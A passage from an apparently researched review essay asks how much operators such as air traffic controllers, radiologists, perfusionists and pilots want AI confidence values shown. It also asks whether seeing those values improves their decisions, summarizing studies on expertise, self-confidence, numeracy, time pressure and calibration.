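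They wanted the advice to be optional and unobtrusive, since they might have no time to respond. One predicted a lot of resistance to anything compulsory. In a later test of the prototype, perfusionists were interested in adjustable thresholds and alerts, because practice varies between hospitals and with experience. The controllers had shown little interest in settings, but a perfusionist might be able to choose them before the operation starts.

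### Radiologists

Doctors who work with medical images have asked for probabilities for some time. For *CheXplain* (2020), researchers surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 physicians who refer patients for scans. Only a third of the referring physicians said they would trust an AI radiologist, while 38 of the 39 would trust a human one. Respondents thought an AI radiologist would have to explain its findings with "probabilities" and "professional knowledge". A clinician quoted in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) compared AI with other clinicians, who give an opinion when asked and add how confident they are.

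For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who read about 31 chest X-rays a day. The doctors in 2020 were imagining a tool, but these radiologists had used one every day for four years. The features they named as most essential were a heatmap, which colours the suspicious areas of the image, and a confidence level for each finding. One radiologist trusted the tool more when it showed confidence levels, while another was mainly interested in the heatmap and in the confidence level "only a little". The interviewers had asked about both features, which may explain some of the enthusiasm.

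These radiologists had also learned from long use that the tool mistakes nipple shadows, bones and heart monitor leads for disease. A radiologist who knows this can discount a high confidence value on such a finding, but a newcomer could not. Some of the radiologists wanted to know how the tool calculates the value, and how often it misses disease or raises a false alarm. One suggested that the tool should either hide ambiguous findings or mark them clearly as uncertain.

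Opinion was most evenly split in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, in which four radiologists used AI to help classify suspicious findings in breast images. Two thought the prediction mattered most for their final decision, and two thought its certainty did. All four said both affected their willingness to change their minds. They reported revising their first judgment when the certainty was 70 to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

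Showing uncertainty need not slow doctors down. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines an AI tool had drawn on spinal scans. When the tool showed its uncertainty, average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds, perhaps because they could go straight to the doubtful parts. Their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and among trainees from 2.8 to 3.7. Faster reviews and greater trust are improvements only if the doctors still catch the tool's errors.

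Radiologists agree more about when AI output should appear. Several of those in Thailand wanted to form their own impression before switching the output on. In *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation*, 66 American radiologists chose between hypothetical AI tools and no AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, they preferred the AI's marks to appear after they had finished their own review. A controller could not delay a go-around warning in this way, because the departing aircraft might be in the air by then.

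Other studies have covered doctors' views on explanations but not confidence values, so they don't show whether those doctors would want a percentage on the screen. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 82% of the radiologists and neurologists in one survey stressed the importance of seeing why an AI tool had given a brain scan its priority. By contrast, in the pathology interviews for *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, most people did not mind a tool with hidden workings as long as someone had properly evaluated it. Several pointed out that pathologists often can't explain their own judgments either.

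### Colleagues and patients

Hospital staff make decisions at very different speeds, and sometimes the same person makes both quick and slow ones. Most of the doctors surveyed for *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022) wanted explanations both during the procedure and afterwards. The perfusionists wanted to review them after surgery. A confidence value that would distract someone in the operating theatre could be useful in the discussion afterwards.

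More people also see the result in a hospital. A tower controller usually acts on a warning alone, but doctors and nurses often have to agree on what to do for a patient. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that these tools become "bargaining chips" within the team, because colleagues will trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. A nurse worried about a patient could find it harder to persuade a doctor if the screen shows a 10% risk. Family doctors interviewed for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* worried that once they had seen a patient's risk, they would feel personally liable for not acting on it quickly enough. Clinicians with this concern may want a number kept off the screen even if it is accurate and easy to read.

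Patients may also ask staff what the number means. AuntMinnie's *U.K. radiographers need boost to explain AI to patients* describes a 2021 survey in which 25 of 86 radiographers who report on images felt confident about explaining AI decisions to patients and carers. *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* describes a study of a tool that predicts whether people with advanced cancer will die within six months. One clinician in the study worried about giving a patient a statistic and then seeing that patient die sooner than it suggested.

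Patient groups consulted for *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was, so that they could weigh their options. A representative of people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, considered it "ethically mandatory" to give patients everything known about a model's performance if they ask, including the uncertainty of its predictions. A doctor who has hidden the confidence value would need a way to show it again if a patient asked.

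## Why do people differ?

Controllers and hospital staff suggested that colleagues might want more on the screen than they did because of "management style" or fewer years in the job. Psychologists would add several other possible reasons. Each matters only if it changes how much an operator gains from a confidence value or how much effort it takes to read one. Most of the relevant experiments measured something related to wanting a confidence value, such as how often people followed the AI, so much of the evidence is indirect.

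### Expertise

An experienced operator often has a plan before the tool offers one. If the two agree, a confidence value adds little, and if they differ, the operator can judge the advice in other ways. Beginners have less to compare the advice with, so they should want the confidence value more. But operators may need experience to know what to do with a value such as 70%.

The closest test comes from ARTIMATION, a research project on explaining AI to air traffic controllers. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) reports on 21 participants, of whom 11 were experts and 10 were students. The abstract reverses these two numbers, but a later paper on the same experiment confirms the split given in the methods section. Participants watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic containing a conflict, studied an AI tool's solution for up to a minute, and then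 drew the solution they would choose.

The tool had three displays. The "black box" showed only the new routes and the instructions to give. The heat map added green zones where each aircraft could safely go and red zones where it could not. The storyboard showed the solution step by step and how long the controller could wait before acting.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Of the students, six favoured the black box for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Students trusted the tool's solutions more than experts did. In the interviews, experts tended to compare its solution with their own and assume theirs was better, while students treated the two as equal.

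The experts were unanimous, but experience may not be the reason. They were also older than the students (41 on average, compared with 22), and the black box looked most like the tools they already used. None of the displays included a confidence value. An expert who finds a heat map too slow might accept one shown as a percentage, which is quicker to read.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, analysed brain recordings from the same participants. They estimated mental workload by dividing the strength of a brain rhythm that rises with effort by the strength of one that falls. The heat map lowered this measure slightly compared with the black box, by about the same amount for experts and students. The experts had therefore preferred the black box even though it seemed to take them more effort. Perhaps they were thinking of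 a full sector, where coloured zones could hide other aircraft, while the recordings covered one conflict at a time. With 21 participants, the analysis could also have missed a real difference between the groups.

The two papers report conflicting questionnaire results. Cartocci and colleagues report that participants were more willing to use the heat map. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found that the black box was significantly more acceptable to participants. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experts' interview answers are better evidence of what they wanted.

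### Confidence in one's own judgement

Self-assured operators should want a confidence value less often, because it is less likely to change their decisions. A nurse who is 95% sure of a diagnosis has little use for a tool whose confidence rarely exceeds 90%, but one who is 60% sure might follow the tool at 80% confidence and not at 55%, so the value could determine the nurse's decision.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting its answer by about 42%.

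The 42% fall is in the odds, which are the chance of adopting the answer divided by the chance of not adopting it, so it is not a fall of 42 percentage points. At the lowest level of confidence, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. Cutting those odds by 42% gives 2.6 to 1, or a 72% chance. At the highest level, they adopted it 35.9% of the time.

The effect is large, but it isn't clearly a difference between people. Students rated their confidence separately for each puzzle, so the same student could give a 1 and then a 5. The researchers also ran this analysis after the fact. They told students only that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so no student saw a confidence value for a particular answer, and none said whether they would have liked one.

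Two other studies found the same pattern. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge 15 images of skin, with help from an AI that was right about 12 of them. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were about a third lower for every ten extra points of initial confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100. Rollwagen and colleagues tested 16 hospital staff and found that those who felt surer of their decisions accepted fewer of the AI's scheduling suggestions when these came without reasons (a correlation of −0.67). Each person rated their confidence once for the whole task, so this is closer to a difference between people. But rejecting the advice may be what made them feel surer.

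Operators who feel no need for a confidence value may be wrong. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Self-confidence can also change. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' average confidence in themselves was 4.25 when a chatbot's answer carried no uncertainty information and 3.96 when the display marked uncertainty about particular relations in the answer. A display chosen to suit an operator's self-confidence might therefore change it.

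### Skill with numbers

People who are comfortable with probabilities can read a percentage quickly and learn more from it, so they should be more willing to have one shown. In the skin cancer experiment, participants rated their familiarity with probability and statistics on a five-point scale. Each extra point more than doubled the odds of switching to the AI's answer when the two disagreed.

About a fifth of those disagreements involved participants who saw no confidence value, so this is weaker support for the idea than it seems. Cao and colleagues did not report whether familiarity mattered more for participants who saw one. People who know statistics may simply have been more willing to trust an AI. The participants also rated themselves, and people can misjudge how well they handle numbers.

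Participants differed substantially in how often they switched to the AI's answer, even after allowing for chance. Some never switched and others always did, but each person disagreed with the AI only seven or eight times on average, so some would have ended up at these extremes by luck. Chance accounts for about a third of the variance in switching rates, by a rough calculation.

Technical knowledge can also lead people to read too much into a number. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people with and without an AI background three robots crossing a hazardous field. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently, and one gave only the numbers behind its choices. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with an AI background were more prone to do so. An operator's enthusiasm for a confidence value is therefore weak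 evidence that the operator will interpret it well.

### Liking for thought, personality and ambiguity

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Someone who enjoys it a lot might welcome a confidence value as something to reason with, while someone who enjoys it less might prefer a plain instruction.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested whether need for cognition or personality predicted over-reliance on AI. They recruited 316 people online to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. People over-relied on the AI when they gave its second-best or wrong answers as their own. Neither need for cognition nor any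 of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) was a statistically significant predictor. Neuroticism, a tendency towards unstable emotions, came closest, with p = 0.07 among people who were not under time pressure. The researchers measured each trait with only a few questions, so they may have missed real effects. They also mention earlier work in which people high in need for cognition gained more from displays designed to make them think.

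Later papers can make such results sound firmer than they are. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites this experiment as evidence that need for cognition and neuroticism can affect reliance on AI, though the experiment gives only a hint of this.

Tolerance of ambiguity seems the most natural explanation, but it could work in either direction. A person who dislikes ambiguity might want a percentage because it makes a vague doubt precise, or might want it hidden because it reminds them that the tool can be wrong. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a study by Ratcliff and Wicke that came close to measuring the wish to see a confidence value, using a scale of how much people prefer to hear about uncertainty. In their experiment with science news, disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. Readers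 with high scores trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it, while readers with low scores found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt.

People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero, so a trial that reports only averages could miss these differences. But news readers aren't responsible for what happens next, and a controller who dislikes uncertainty in a newspaper may still want to know about it when an aircraft is on approach.

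### Accountability and the two kinds of error

Operators have to answer for their decisions, which could make them want a confidence value or want to avoid one. A recorded 92% helps justify following the tool, but a recorded 40% may be awkward for an operator who followed it anyway and was wrong. The evidence comes mainly from interviews. The controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues wanted explanations for reports and supervisors, whereas some family doctors feared liability once they had seen a patient's risk.

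Accountability probably explains differences between jobs and occasions better than differences between two controllers in the same tower, who answer to the same rules. It could also lead someone to want the confidence value recorded but not shown on the screen. Researchers could test the effect of accountability by telling a random half of participants that they would have to justify their decisions afterwards, and letting everyone choose whether to see the value.

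Whether operators want a confidence value is most clearly linked to how they weigh false alarms against misses. Under the cost rule, they need the value most when their own weighting differs greatly from the one built into a fixed alert.

The skin cancer experiment shows how far such a weighting may shift decisions. Cao and colleagues told participants that cancer was the less likely answer, and only 3 of the 15 images showed it, but participants initially chose it in 59% of cases. They were wrong about 54% of the harmless images but only 21% of the cancers. False alarms made up 91% of their initial errors, but this figure exaggerates their caution because most of the images were harmless, and tossing a coin would have produced about 80%. Participants were also less willing to switch to the AI's answer if they had first said "cancer".

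The researchers think participants regarded a missed cancer as the worse mistake. This is plausible, though some participants may just have found ordinary moles suspicious. The result also describes the group as a whole. Nobody asked each participant how much worse a missed cancer would be, so the experiment can't show whether people who weigh the two mistakes unusually are the ones who want a confidence value. Marusich and colleagues suggest, as a subject for research, that risk-averse people may underuse an accurate AI and risk-takers may trust a faulty one too much.

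### Do personal characteristics matter at all?

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, ask whether personalising explanations is a worthwhile line of research. They recruited 149 people online, aged 18 to 67, to check an AI tool's labelling of internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label and showed how much weight each carried. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could.

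The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and Big Five personality traits. They compared these with how much participants engaged with the tool, how much they trusted it, how well they thought they understood it, and how they scored on a 12-question test of understanding. Only age and openness were related to test scores. On the test, which was marked out of 15, a person 30 years older than another scored about 1.7 points lower on average, and a person one point higher in openness, on a seven-point scale, scored about half a point lower. Together, age and personality explained only about 11% of the variation in scores.

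Even the openness result may be unreliable. The researchers tested 32 combinations of characteristic and outcome, and one or two of these would probably look significant by chance. They also measured openness with only two questions, from a short test that is known to measure it poorly. The result for age is stronger.

Age, gender and a short personality test are the easiest things to collect on a sign-up form, but they predicted very little, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to choose a display that way. The sample was large enough to detect moderate effects but could have missed small ones. Swaroop and colleagues also found no significant effect of personality, using a different task and a larger sample. Based on these two studies, personality is a weak basis for deciding who sees a confidence value.

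However, everyone in Nimmo and colleagues' study saw the tool's confidence in each label and nobody could turn it off, so the study can't show who would want the value or who would benefit from it. Even a controller who understands a percentage perfectly may not want it displayed.

The study was also a poor test of expertise. The participants were lay people who mostly rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10, and sorting comments for 20 minutes has little in common with a job that takes years to learn. Mistakes had no serious consequences. The study did not measure need for cognition, skill with numbers, confidence in one's own judgement or how people weigh errors. Highlighted words may also suit almost everyone, in which case the study would show little difference between people.

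Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and call for tests with real decisions. They suggest that designers look first at larger groups, such as data scientists, experts in the field and auditors. This suggestion fits the results of ARTIMATION, where the clearest division was between experts and students.

In the comment study, how well participants thought they understood the tool had almost no correlation with how well they did on the test (0.014). This should worry anyone who relies on interviews, because operators who say a confidence value is clear and those who say it is confusing may be equally poor judges of whether they understand it.

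### The same person under pressure

Some apparent differences between people may come from when researchers asked them. A controller questioned in a quiet office and another questioned after a hectic shift could give opposite answers, even if both would want the same thing in each situation.

Swaroop and colleagues show that time pressure can change behaviour. They randomly assigned people to solve the alien puzzles with or without on-screen timers. When the AI's advice appeared at the start of each puzzle, people without timers followed it in 41% of the cases where it was second-best or wrong, compared with 59% for people with timers. Average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds with timers. Because the assignment was random, the differences between the groups are due to the situation.

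In another experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working under time pressure, they kept working in much the same way without it. A controller's choice of display may likewise depend on the previous hour as well as the current traffic.

The ARTIMATION interviews also suggest that workload affects how much help and explanation operators want. Most participants saw little use for the tool's solutions when only two aircraft were in conflict. They thought they would be more willing to accept a solution in complex traffic or under a heavy workload, but they would also have the least time then to study a heat map. An operator may therefore want more help but less explanation when busy. Such an operator might want confidence shown as a grade or colour in heavy traffic and as an exact figure in quiet traffic.

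None of these experiments varied the stakes for the same person. The skin cancer task was hypothetical, and the task involving aliens put no lives at risk. It remains unclear whether someone who ignores a confidence value on a routine case would look for it when a mistake could be fatal.

### Telling a lasting preference from a passing one

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to offer the same operators the same choice many times. Suppose controllers A and B can switch the confidence value on or off, and each works ten quiet shifts and ten busy ones. The table shows how many shifts each controller works with the value on, in four imaginary cases.

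| What is going on | A, quiet | A, busy | B, quiet | B, busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting personal preference | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Response to workload | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Passing preference | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Personal preference and workload together | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The value is on for 20 of the 40 shifts in every case, so the total doesn't show which case applies. Personal settings would make sense in the first case. In the second, a display that changes with traffic would suit both controllers. In the third, there is no stable preference to base personal settings on.

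To distinguish lasting preferences from passing ones, a study would need to record each operator's choices repeatedly under similar conditions, because a preference that changes between two equally quiet shifts is a passing one. It would also need to cover enough shifts for operators to get used to the display, and to record how well the tool had been performing. Without that record, an operator who switched the confidence value off after a run of false alarms might appear to have a lasting dislike of numbers.

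Swaroop and colleagues come closest to such a test. People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of their session tended to do so in the second half, both with and without time pressure. In the experiment with alternating blocks, though, behaviour in a first block without timers did not predict behaviour in later blocks. The evidence for a stable trait comes from 20 minutes of puzzles on one day. Some of those who over-relied may have found the puzzles harder than others did, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone wanted a confidence value.

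Marusich and colleagues note that most research on trust in automation measures it at a single point in time. In studies that follow it over time, people's trust appears to change less and less as they gain experience, at least when the system's reliability stays the same. If preferences for a confidence display settle in a similar way, what operators say after months of use should be a better guide to what they want than what they say on the first day.

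## Does seeing a confidence value improve decisions, and for whom?

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is an early and unusually realistic test of whether a confidence value improves decisions. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence.

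Pilots who received the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work, which matters because ice on the tail can require the opposite action to ice on the wings. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An aid's overall accuracy is little help in deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and a pilot working alone is right 70% of the time. If the pilot knows only these figures, they do best to follow the aid every time, and are right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the aid shows 95% confidence on half of its outputs and 65% on the other half, and both values are accurate. If the pilot follows the aid on the first half and relies on their own judgement on the second, they are right 82.5% of the time. If the values were 85% and 75%, the pilot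 would have no reason to overrule the aid on either half, so seeing them would not improve the pilot's accuracy.

Even perfect use of the confidence value improves results by only 2.5 percentage points in this example. The real pilots could also see how the aircraft responded, and a low value may have made them more willing to try something else.

### Smaller gains in online experiments

Most later experiments have used members of the public and tasks with little at stake. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people read short descriptions and judged, for example, whether a student would pass a class. One group had no help, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its confidence. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right.

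The prediction alone improved accuracy considerably. Adding the confidence value improved it further, by roughly a quarter as much, judging from the test statistics. This second gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the value were also better at knowing when they were right, and they took no longer to decide.

The confidence values were better than most workplaces could expect. The researchers produced them by running the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. They checked the results against the true answers before showing them to anyone, and write that the method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. A tool in use can't check its current predictions this way, so the small gain is probably close to the best case for this kind of task.

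Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the confidence value were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw just the prediction. Participants had the same information as the AI, which left them little to add. A nurse at the bedside often has information that a tool lacks, so might gain more from seeing when the tool's confidence is low.

The skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues compared four displays: no confidence value, the network's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, and the calibrated value expressed as frequencies. Only participants who saw frequencies followed the AI more often when its confidence was higher. When participants and the AI had made the same mistake, those who saw no confidence value became 13 points surer of themselves on a 100-point scale, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less sure.

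Showing confidence as frequencies did not stop participants from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong and a participant had started with the right answer, those who saw frequencies switched to the wrong one in 12 of 21 cases, and those who saw no confidence value did so in 8 of 18. Participants did not find frequencies easier to understand than percentages. Across all four displays, accuracy rose from 53% to 67% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right in 80% of cases.

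The frequencies may have worked partly because of their odd wording. For a confidence of 72%, people read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The last number is roughly the confidence multiplied by itself, so it falls faster than the confidence. At 95% confidence it would be about 90. A drop of 23 points in confidence therefore looks like a drop of almost 40, which may be why people noticed it.

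Only about a dozen people saw each display, so frequencies need testing with more people before anyone treats them as the best format. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single value with a range, and a needle with a pattern of dots, and found no significant differences in accuracy.

### The condition for a gain

The example of the pilot and the aid can be turned into a general rule. If the AI and the person disagree, and the person wants to be right as often as possible, the person should follow the AI when

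P(AI is right | c) > h,

where c is the confidence value on the screen and h is the person's own chance of being right. The value can improve decisions only if the left side is above h in some cases and below it in others. In other words, it must separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones well enough to pick out cases in which the person would do better. Someone who is better than the AI even at its most confident has little use for the value, and neither does someone who is only guessing, since they should nearly always follow the AI.

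Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this separation matters in *Beyond Accuracy*. They showed 110 people animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs. The second column of the table gives the chance that a right answer from the AI had a higher confidence value than a wrong one, so at 50% the value didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

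| AI's accuracy | How well confidence separated right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People did about as well as the AI alone when the confidence value was useless, and 12 points better than the AI when the value was nearly perfect. The AI in the bottom row was right less often than the others, but it helped more than any of the first three because people could tell when to ignore its advice. A hospital that chooses a tool by accuracy alone could therefore buy the less helpful one.

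People also came fairly close to the best accuracy they could have reached. In the fourth row, someone who used the AI's answer whenever it was right and their own answer otherwise would have been right about 84% of the time (66% plus 53% of the remaining 34%), assuming people were as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong as on the rest. No group saw the AI's answers without confidence values, so the experiment shows the benefit of a good value over a poor one, but gives only indirect evidence that showing a value is better than showing none.

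Some current AI models don't meet this condition. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares three models' confidence in their leading diagnosis with dermatologists' opinions. Across 318 cases, the models' average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. Their confidence hardly varied and was at best weakly related to how difficult the case was. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many that dermatologists found uncertain. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help much, because they would still hardly differ between patients.

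Comparing several AIs can be harder still. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analyses trivia tournaments in which teams saw answers and confidence scores from more than one AI. When teams chose by the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time, while picking an AI at random would have been right 59.4% of the time across all questions. The comparison is slightly unfair because teams may have used the scores only when they were stuck, and they gave the scores as a reason in just 2.2% of decisions. But it's also possible that 80% from one AI meant something different from 80% from another, and the teams had no easy way to check.

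### Learning to correct a biased value

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence scale if the values still separate a tool's right answers from its wrong ones well. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answer to the dots task with its confidence, and asked only whether the answer was right. All the colours were equally common, so the confidence value was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and after each of 50 rounds, participants immediately learned whether their judgement was correct.

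| AI's confidence | Best rule for judging the AI right | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The researchers describe this learning with a simple model:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

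The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number b measures a person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, the person adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the result was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 10% to mean about 29%. By the last round, b had fallen to −1.9 among people with the overconfident AI, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 13%.

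Reversal was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed ended with w close to zero, so they had apparently stopped paying attention to the value without discovering that they could reverse it.

These results are encouraging, but operators would rarely have such good conditions for learning. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so clearly that a perfect observer would have scored 97%, and feedback was immediate. At the go-around rate in the SafeOPS data, a tool that caught every go-around and raised no false alarms would need about 14,000 approaches to produce 50 warnings. The feedback could also mislead, since a controller's own order to go around can make a warning come true. Correcting the confidence scale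 before the tool goes into use is safer than relying on operators to correct it in their heads.

Training may be an exception. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were far too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and the third saw only the AI's answers.

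Only the group shown overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average gap between their stated probabilities and the true frequencies shrank by 4.6 percentage points. All three groups became slightly better at telling the cells apart, by similar amounts. People had started out very overconfident, and the cautious AI seems to have led them to give less confident answers. This may be a useful effect of people's general tendency to drift towards an AI's level of confidence. A cautious display could be worth using for trainees who will later work without the AI, even though it would understate how far to trust the AI during a real case.

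### Confidence in parts of an answer

A chatbot's answer can mix claims that are almost certainly right with doubtful ones, so a single percentage may not show which part needs checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one value for the whole answer, values for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. They could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

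Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. People agreed more often whether or not the model was right, so the shading did not improve their decisions. Showing a confidence value for each reasoning step did not significantly change agreement, but it reduced checking. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

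One participant who saw the reasoning steps said the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. The steps were shown as an interactive diagram of arguments for and against the answer, so the diagram may have reduced checking more than the confidence values did. The model, GPT-4o mini, was also an older one, and it often gave high confidence values for wrong answers. Even with a better model, though, people may treat a detailed account of an answer's weak points as a substitute for checking them, when it is meant to show them where to check.

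### Who gains most

The rule for following the AI implies that the same person will benefit in some cases but not others. Papantonis and Belle (2025, *Why not both?*) tested this by asking people to guess whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its probability, its past success with each kind of answer, or an explanation. Accuracy rose mainly when the participant was unsure and the model's confidence was high. Explanations helped people understand the model but did not make them more accurate.

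To apply the rule well, people also need to know how accurate they are themselves. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses data from radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Those who were less accurate on their own improved more with AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose self-confidence better matched their accuracy also improved more, which makes sense because overconfident people tend to reject good advice. However, these are associations, and they concern AI assistance in general rather than confidence values specifically. Some radiologists may also have scored badly without AI through bad luck, in which case they would have improved anyway.

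In the skin cancer experiment, age mattered as well as familiarity with statistics. Cao and colleagues found that the odds of switching to the AI's answer rose by about 6% with each year of age, so someone ten years older had 1.8 times the odds. The AI was right in 77% of disagreements, so switching was usually the right choice. But participants who switched often were not necessarily better at judging when to switch, and switching as often with a less accurate AI could have made their decisions worse. Participants were 26 on average, so the results don't show how a 55-year-old nurse would respond.

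Self-knowledge and uncertainty about the case seem more promising than age as signs of who will benefit, but they are harder to observe. An operator would have to state their own confidence before seeing the AI's, which might be possible when reading an X-ray but would take too long on a busy approach.

### Preferring the less helpful display

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people saw. Operators could simply choose for themselves if they tended to choose what helps them, but an experiment with helicopter pilots gives reason to doubt that they do. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022), eight pilots flew a simulated helicopter between targets while avoiding bad weather and saving fuel. A basic display showed the targets and weather. An advisory display added a single recommended route, and a third display showed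 the range of possible routes and left the choice to the pilot.

The software behind both advanced displays could only plan routes with at most one turn, so the researchers included two situations it could not handle properly. In one, the shortest route had two turns and ran through a gap between areas of bad weather. In the other, new bad weather appeared across the recommended route.

| Pilots who chose the best route | Basic display | Advisory display | Range of routes |
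|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the weather | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New bad weather | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both situations | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Pilots still preferred the advisory display, especially when new weather had made its advice plainly wrong. They knew they could not fly the recommended route, but half of them kept to its general direction and took the longer way round. The difference was statistically significant for the gap but not for new weather alone.

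Friesen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Pilots may have rated how useful such a display could be in principle, or how convenient it was, and many did not realise they had chosen a worse route. They also had some reason to like the advisory display. On the course without new weather, nobody using it overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the rest of the course, while pilots made four such mistakes with the basic display and five with the range of routes.

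Ordinary experience might not change pilots' minds, because they would remember the many legs on which the recommended route was fine. In the 16 unusual situations, pilots chose a poor route 10 times with the advisory display and twice with either alternative, a difference of 50 percentage points. If such a situation arose on one leg in 100, the advisory display would lead to one extra poor choice in every 200 legs.

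The experiment shows that experienced professionals can prefer a display that makes their decisions worse in the situations where they most need to think for themselves. It did not test a confidence value, and adding one might not have helped, because the software had no data on the new weather and a value based on its own calculations could have stayed high.

### When people can tell what helps

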